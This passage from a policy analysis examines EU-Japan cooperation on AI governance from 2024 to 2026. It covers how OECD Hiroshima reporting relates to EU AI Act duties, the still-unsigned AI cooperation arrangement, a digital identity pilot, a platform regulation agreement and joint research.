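Suppose a company in Osaka trained a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, published an OECD report in October 2026, and plans to offer the model in the EU in early 2027.

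The model is three times over the threshold for systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission and comply with Articles 53 and 55. Because the company is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative there (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

The developer can reuse much of its earlier work. In the 2025 questionnaire, 29 of the 39 questions cover risk, security, transparency or governance, and most of these relate at least loosely to an EU duty. The red-teaming records behind the developer's answers on testing can go into the technical documentation and support the evaluation under Article 55. Its controls on access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) count towards the cybersecurity requirement, and its published account of the model's limits is a good start on the information required for companies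 that build on the model. The eight questions on research, education and social benefits have no equivalent in either article.

Most of what the company reuses is the evidence behind its report. The report describes how an organisation generally works, whereas the EU AI Office needs results for a particular model. The company will have to add the missing details, assess systemic risks at EU level, and set up a way to report serious incidents to the Office. An internal incident log would help with reporting, but sharing incidents with other developers does not meet the reporting duty.

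Copyright could be the most expensive gap. Japanese law generally lets developers copy works to train AI, so a company that trained its model lawfully in Japan may never have checked whether copyright holders had opted out under EU law. Removing particular works from a finished model is much harder than leaving them out of the training data. The company's OECD answer on intellectual property would not reveal the problem unless the company chose to mention it. The company also needs to write the public summary of its training content.

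The company can then sign the EU Code of Practice or submit its own evidence. If it does not sign, it could compare its OECD answers with the EU code's measures to identify gaps. The OECD answers give no presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The OECD also warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

A company with a smaller model would save less work. The Hiroshima Code of Conduct overlaps most with Article 55 of the EU law, which generally does not apply to models below the threshold for systemic risk. The company would mainly need documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, and its work on the Hiroshima code would help only with the documentation.

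### "International approaches" in Article 56

The Act does leave room for foreign codes, since *Article 56* says the EU AI Office must encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". *Recital 116* extends this to reviewing and adapting the codes. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cites the phrase and lists international approaches among its influences, along with research and industry practice.

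The phrase governs only how the EU code is drafted. The EU AI Office can comply by considering the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and then choosing something different, and a company cannot invoke the phrase to have an OECD report accepted as proof of compliance. But it does give Japan a legal basis for proposing changes. The EU AI Office has said it will review the EU Code of Practice at least every two years, so a first review is due by July 2027. Japanese officials could propose, for example, that signatories may reuse their OECD answers wherever the two codes call for the same information. That would be a concrete step toward fulfilling the 2024 pledge to build interoperability on the Hiroshima AI Process.

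### Whether a voluntary code can be a bridge

Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the Hiroshima Code of Conduct should be a common framework for the G7. They call the agreement "a promising signal of international alignment". A common framework would appeal to companies because they could run one set of tests for Japan and the EU, even if the two enforce their rules differently.

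*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) supports part of this argument. It compares the EU AI Act with two voluntary instruments, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the American NIST framework, and concludes that companies can reuse work and evidence across all three. But it describes the fit as "structural, not legal", because certification under the ISO standard does not amount to conformity with the Act. An OECD report is even weaker evidence of conformity, because nobody certifies it.

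Climate reporting is a more hopeful precedent, though it also suggests that voluntary reports have limited effects. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies' inconsistent voluntary disclosures gave way to a common framework in 2017 and later to mandatory standards. The Hiroshima questionnaire could be an early step on a similar path. However, the paper also cites evidence that British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once reporting became compulsory, and it calls the OECD reporting framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

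Their own study of public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies found that 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The study did not assess OECD reports, and its sample excludes several leading developers that were not listed. Still, a regulator would have reason to worry about relying on open questions, which let companies choose which risks to disclose.

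There are also signs that influence runs mostly outward from the EU. Hersey found that companies emphasised EU legislation when they explained their AI governance to the OECD. At the October 2025 seminar, Ikegai Naoto, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, said that EU digital laws, including the AI Act, had also influenced Japan. If companies design their safety work for the EU and then describe it in an OECD report, the two sets of rules fit together, but the binding EU law determines what that work involves.

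The work does overlap, as supporters say, although the sceptics are right about legal status. The EU AI Office, MIC and Japan AISI could make better use of this overlap without amending any law. They could publish a question-by-question comparison of the OECD questionnaire and the EU Code of Practice, showing which answers a company can reuse and what evidence it has to add.

Going further would require a harmonised EU standard that matches an international one used in Japan, so that passing the same tests could give a system a presumption of conformity in Europe. That would be slow, given how late the EU's standards for high-risk systems already are. Accepting OECD reports directly would require someone to verify them first, and neither the OECD nor the Japanese government has taken on that job.

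## 2025 and 2026: the third and fourth ministerial meetings and what was delivered

The partnership's later statements did not bring an OECD report any closer to being accepted as evidence in Europe. The Digital Partnership Council held its third meeting in Tokyo on 12 May 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, co-chaired it with Digital Minister Taira Masaaki, MIC's state minister Adachi Masashi and METI's parliamentary vice-minister Takeuchi Shinji.

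In the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the third meeting* (2025), Japan and the EU reaffirmed their commitment to innovation and trustworthy AI, and said they were "working towards signing an Administrative Arrangement for further cooperation on AI". They also agreed to advance the results of the Hiroshima AI Process, promote it beyond the G7 and keep exchanging information.

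The ministers said little about AI in May 2025. They mentioned neither the EU's AI Act nor Japan's, though both were about to reach important milestones. They also left out the EU AI Office and Japan AISI, which were to work together under the arrangement promised in 2024. The Japanese bill had not yet passed, which may explain some of this caution.

### The July 2025 summit

On 23 July 2025, Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru met António Costa, the president of the European Council, and Ursula von der Leyen in Tokyo. They issued a joint statement with two attachments, one on deliverables and priorities and the other on a new "Competitiveness Alliance", according to *The 30th Japan-EU Summit* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025). The *Joint statement following the EU-Japan Summit 2025* includes AI among the areas of cooperation, although the AI arrangement was still only a plan. CADE's *EU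 and Japan deepen strategic digital, cybersecurity, and AI cooperation* (2025) also lists responsible AI governance among the leaders' shared priorities.

That day, the Japan Fair Trade Commission and two European Commission departments signed an arrangement on digital markets in an online ceremony, according to the Mission of Japan to the EU's *Cooperation Arrangement between the Japan Fair Trade Commission and the European Commission* (2025). The arrangement lets them exchange information about Japan's smartphone software law and the EU's Digital Markets Act.

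In May, the ministers had said they were working towards signing an "Administrative Arrangement" for this document, as they had for the AI one. The competition officials finished theirs in ten weeks and signed it as a "Cooperation Arrangement". The AI document's name changed in the same way in 2026, so the change probably has little to do with its content.

### Five points on AI in Brussels

The ministers met again in Brussels on 5 May 2026, and Hayashi Yoshimasa, MIC's minister, attended. The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council put AI alongside quantum technology in a chapter on innovation; a year earlier, AI had come under global digital governance. The ministers made five points.

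They committed to signing the arrangement, which would now cover AI research, innovation and safety. They would also seek to align their positions in international forums such as the United Nations, and encourage more governments and companies, including some from the Global South, to support the Hiroshima principles and join the Hiroshima Friends Group. On regulation, they noted that both AI Acts were taking effect and acknowledged the importance of closer cooperation "to enhance mutual understanding of governance frameworks".

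The other two points were new. Officials would exchange best practices on using AI in public administration, which suits the Digital Agency and requires no agreement on how to regulate companies. The ministers also welcomed cooperation on the international AI summits, "including toward the potential hosting of an AI Summit in Japan", but they gave no date and the wording does not commit Japan to hosting one.

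Officials had settled almost all of the AI text before the ministers arrived. The AI points in the draft of the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's statement that went to EU member states on 17 April differ from the final version by one word: the two sides were committed to "concluding" the arrangement, which became "signing". Negotiators made larger changes elsewhere, for example removing a paragraph on protecting sensitive data and rewriting the one on digital identity. They may have found the AI text easy to agree on, or they may not have thought it worth reopening.

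### How the promises changed

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned document on AI | None | "Administrative arrangement" for the EU AI Office and Japan AISI | "Administrative Arrangement" on AI | "Cooperation Arrangement" on AI research, innovation and safety |
| The two sides' AI rules | Regular updates | Greater interoperability | No specific promise | Better "mutual understanding" |
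| EU and Japanese AI frameworks named | None | AI Pact and AI Guidelines for Business | None | EU AI Act and Japan's AI Act |
| Hiroshima AI Process | Contribute to it | Promote it beyond the G7 and share information on supporters | Advance its results and promote it beyond the G7 | Recruit governments and companies, including from the Global South |

The 2024 pledge to make the two sides' AI rules more interoperable does not reappear in the AI paragraphs of 2025 or 2026. "Mutual understanding" is a weaker aim that was already in the founding text of 2022. In the introduction to the 2026 chapter on AI and quantum technology, the two sides went further, writing that their collaboration "focuses on aligning governance frameworks". But they did not repeat this in the paragraph on regulating AI, where it would have mattered most.

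In 2026, the ministers still used the word "interoperability" for digital identity credentials and for the shared systems through which companies exchange data. They also set up a Data Strategy Working Group to make their data policies more interoperable, a year after they started discussing one, but did not create a similar group for AI rules. The ministers called secure data flows essential for developing AI, so the data group's work may help AI developers.

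The most likely reason for the change is that Japan had settled on a law with few specific duties. After that, further progress depended mainly on the EU accepting evidence prepared by companies for Japanese or G7 purposes. The EU had little to gain from doing so, and in May 2026 it was still amending its own Act.

Naming the two laws was still a small step forward, because officials now have specific texts to compare. Although Japan's AI Act imposes no fines, the ministers referred to its "enforcement", which is probably a translation of the Japanese term for a law's entry into force.

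### The arrangement since May 2026

The Cooperation Arrangement was still unsigned after the 2026 meeting. According to the Commission's press release, which the EU-Japan Centre republished as *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* (2026), the two sides had committed to conclude it. The ministers "reaffirmed their shared commitment to promoting" trustworthy AI "as well as signing a Cooperation Arrangement", which could be read to mean that they signed one in Brussels. MIC's *Results of the fourth meeting of the Japan-EU Digital Partnership Council* (2026) shortens this sentence further and leaves out what the arrangement would cover.

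They do not appear to have signed it since. Ministers from both sides met in Brussels two days later to discuss trade, industry and economic security, but the *Joint press statement on the 7th EU–Japan High-Level Economic Dialogue* (2026) does not mention AI by name. The ministers looked ahead to the next EU–Japan summit, where leaders could sign or announce such a document.

That summit had not taken place by late October. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-EU Relations* (2026) lists 18 events between 26 March and 27 October, including talks on defence, fisheries and foreign disinformation, but no summit. The list is weak evidence about whether the arrangement was signed, because it omits the Digital Partnership Council's May meeting and could also omit a signing by officials.

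Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae spoke with von der Leyen for about 20 minutes on 17 June, during the G7 summit in Évian. *Meeting between Prime Minister Takaichi and President von der Leyen*, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, mentions advanced technology, steel tariffs and research funding, but no AI arrangement. On 7 July, Foreign Minister Motegi Toshimitsu met Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, in Ankara. The Japanese foreign ministry's summary of that meeting does not mention AI.

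The latest working-level talks on AI that either side has publicised seem to be the two dialogues of March 2026, before the Brussels meeting. The arrangement would have been useful in the autumn, when the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, because the EU AI Office and Japan AISI could have compared their methods for testing AI agents. The next scheduled occasion to report progress is the Digital Partnership Council's fifth meeting, in Tokyo in 2027.

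### Digital identity: from a memorandum to a pilot

Work on digital identity began with a memorandum of cooperation in 2024. By May 2025, officials had written a scoping document for a possible pilot project on academic records, and by May 2026 they had run the pilot.

The pilot used digital identity wallets, which are apps that hold official documents, and verifiable credentials, which are documents with an electronic signature or seal that the recipient can check. The two sides tested whether a student's academic record could be issued, stored, presented and verified across borders. They concluded that it could, using their existing systems, even though these differ in governance and technical design.

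The pilot covered one kind of document and used prototype wallets, a detail negotiators added to the statement after the April draft. It does not oblige a university in Milan to admit a student on the basis of a Japanese digital record. Legal recognition is moving more slowly for electronic signatures, where the two sides had only "initiated contact" about how they might verify each other's accredited providers. The two sides did answer a technical question through the pilot, which is more than they have produced jointly on AI.

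### Platform regulation: an agreement between two enforcers

Cooperation on online platforms advanced in similar steps. In 2024, the two sides agreed to explore a regular channel for sharing information about platform rules, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *EU and Japan advance joint work* (2024). In 2025, they planned deeper discussions between MIC and DG CONNECT. On 5 May 2026, Imagawa, MIC's vice-minister for international affairs, and Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, signed a Cooperation Arrangement in front of Hayashi and Virkkunen.

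MIC's *Signing of a Cooperation Arrangement* (2026) describes an exchange of information to help each side enforce its own law: the Digital Services Act in the EU and the Information Distribution Platform Act in Japan. It covers three subjects:

- how openly platforms explain their content moderation policies and tools;
- the transparency reports that platforms have to publish;
- the systems through which people report illegal content or violations of their rights, including how platforms handle these reports and inform the users affected.

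The European Commission's *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* (2026) likewise lists platform regulation among the areas of stronger cooperation.

This modest arrangement gives MIC and DG CONNECT each a named counterpart and an agreed list of three subjects to discuss. If a platform gives the two regulators different accounts of how it handles complaints, they can use this channel to compare them. The arrangement does not create the common reporting templates proposed in the 2022 founding text, and its subjects do not include the protection of minors, which the ministers emphasised in both 2025 and 2026.

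### Why AI moved more slowly

Platform and competition officials had an advantage because the bodies that signed do similar jobs. MIC and DG CONNECT both enforce platform laws, and each can use what the other learns about a company. The EU AI Office has no such counterpart in Japan, where the Cabinet Office leads on the country's own AI Act.

Differences in legal force cannot be the whole explanation, because the two sides are also working towards mutual recognition of cybersecurity schemes for internet-connected products. The EU's scheme is a binding law, the Cyber Resilience Act, while Japan's is a voluntary label, JC-STAR. Officials can compare the two because both contain security requirements that can be checked on a particular product. AI has fewer such requirements, and the EU's technical standards for AI are late.

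Cooperation can also go ahead when the Cabinet Office is involved. It signed the letter of intent on quantum technology with the Commission in May 2025, and within a year the two sides had launched Q-Neko, a joint research project that combines quantum computers with conventional supercomputers. They had already opened a call for research proposals when they signed the letter, so they had a specific project in view.

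Over the same period, the AI arrangement grew from cooperation between two safety bodies in 2024 to one that, by 2026, was also to cover research and innovation. More ministries and Commission departments therefore have a reason to comment on the text. The wider scope may explain the delay better than any disagreement over regulation, although neither side has published a draft that would settle the question.

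The identity pilot suggests a simpler way to begin. The EU AI Office and Japan AISI could choose one risk, run the same test on one model in Japanese and a few European languages, and publish where their results differ. They would find out whether their methods are compatible without having to agree on what the law should require of the developer.

### Joint research

The partnership's clearest practical work involving AI is in telecommunications research. The 6G MIRAI-HARMONY project began in April 2025. Companies and academic teams from both sides are developing "AI-native" mobile networks, which are designed from the start to use AI in their operation. By May 2026, according to the ministers, the teams had progressed towards a common approach to 6G standards and were applying recent advances in AI to radio networks.

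The joint statements do not credit a particular ministry with the project, but telecommunications is MIC's field, so MIC is very probably responsible for the Japanese half. The statements also give no budget for the project. For joint 6G research, Ikeda pointed to Japan's Beyond 5G fund and the EU's Horizon Europe programme. The project may well produce better networks and shared standards, but it is about using AI in telecommunications, and regulators will not learn from it how to test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities.

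Japan's association to Horizon Europe could support a much wider range of AI research. Japan became the programme's 23rd associated country on 30 July 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Japan officially joins EU's Horizon Europe research programme* (2026). The association covers Pillar II, which funds multinational projects on climate, energy, health and the digital economy. Pillar II has €52.4 billion of the programme's €93.5 billion budget for 2021 to 2027.

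Japanese organisations can now join or lead research consortia on equal terms with European ones and receive EU funding, and Japan pays into the budget to cover their participation. This is simpler than the 6G model, in which each side selected and funded its own team. For example, a university in Kyoto and one in Munich can apply together for a project on AI in medicine, and a single set of evaluators decides on their application.

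But the association came late in the programme. Transitional arrangements had allowed Japanese organisations to apply for Pillar II money since January 2026, so they will have had access to about two of its seven years of calls. EUbusiness gives no amount reserved for AI or for projects with Japanese members, and AI researchers will have to compete with everyone else.

The Digital Partnership deserves only limited credit. Negotiators concluded the talks on the association in December 2025. The ministers welcomed the result in May 2026 and said they would develop joint research on subjects including AI and quantum technology. They also welcomed the conclusion of talks on extending the EU's data protection decision on Japan to academia and research. Once in force, the extension should make it easier for European researchers to share personal data with Japanese colleagues, which matters for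 AI projects that train on data such as medical records.

### What outsiders make of it

The day before the Brussels meeting, the European Business Council in Japan (2026) and JBCE welcomed the partnership's "continued progress" and called it a key pillar of Japan–EU relations. They also urged officials to speed up concrete joint projects and co-investment in areas such as AI. Their members would benefit from such investment, but the fact that companies were still asking for concrete projects after four years suggests that these had been slow to appear.

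The results are mixed under Csernatoni and Pejsova's test of whether the parties turn their intentions into visible deliverables. Digital identity passes, at least as a pilot, and platform regulation passes because it produced a signed document. The AI arrangement fails so far. The 6G project passes as research but does little to fulfil the 2022 promises on trustworthy AI.

Officials justify the partnership partly on economic security grounds, which the AI paragraphs barely mention. Asked about countering high-risk Chinese companies, Virkkunen pointed to Japan's "excellent expertise" in AI, quantum technologies, semiconductors and cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *EU and Japan seek to strengthen cooperation on data exchange*. Matsumoto Hisashi, Taira's successor as digital minister, called the digital sector a pillar of economic security. On this view, a chip supply agreement or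 a new cable route may matter more than compatible AI rules, and the partnership has done better than its AI record suggests.

In the 2026 statement, the ministers addressed the business groups' main concern. They said the partnership would "increasingly progress towards the creation of concrete and substantial deliverables" and that they needed industry's involvement and more pilot projects. The same passage was already in the draft of 17 April, so it was not a reply to the groups. The ministers had made nearly the same promise in Tokyo in 2025.
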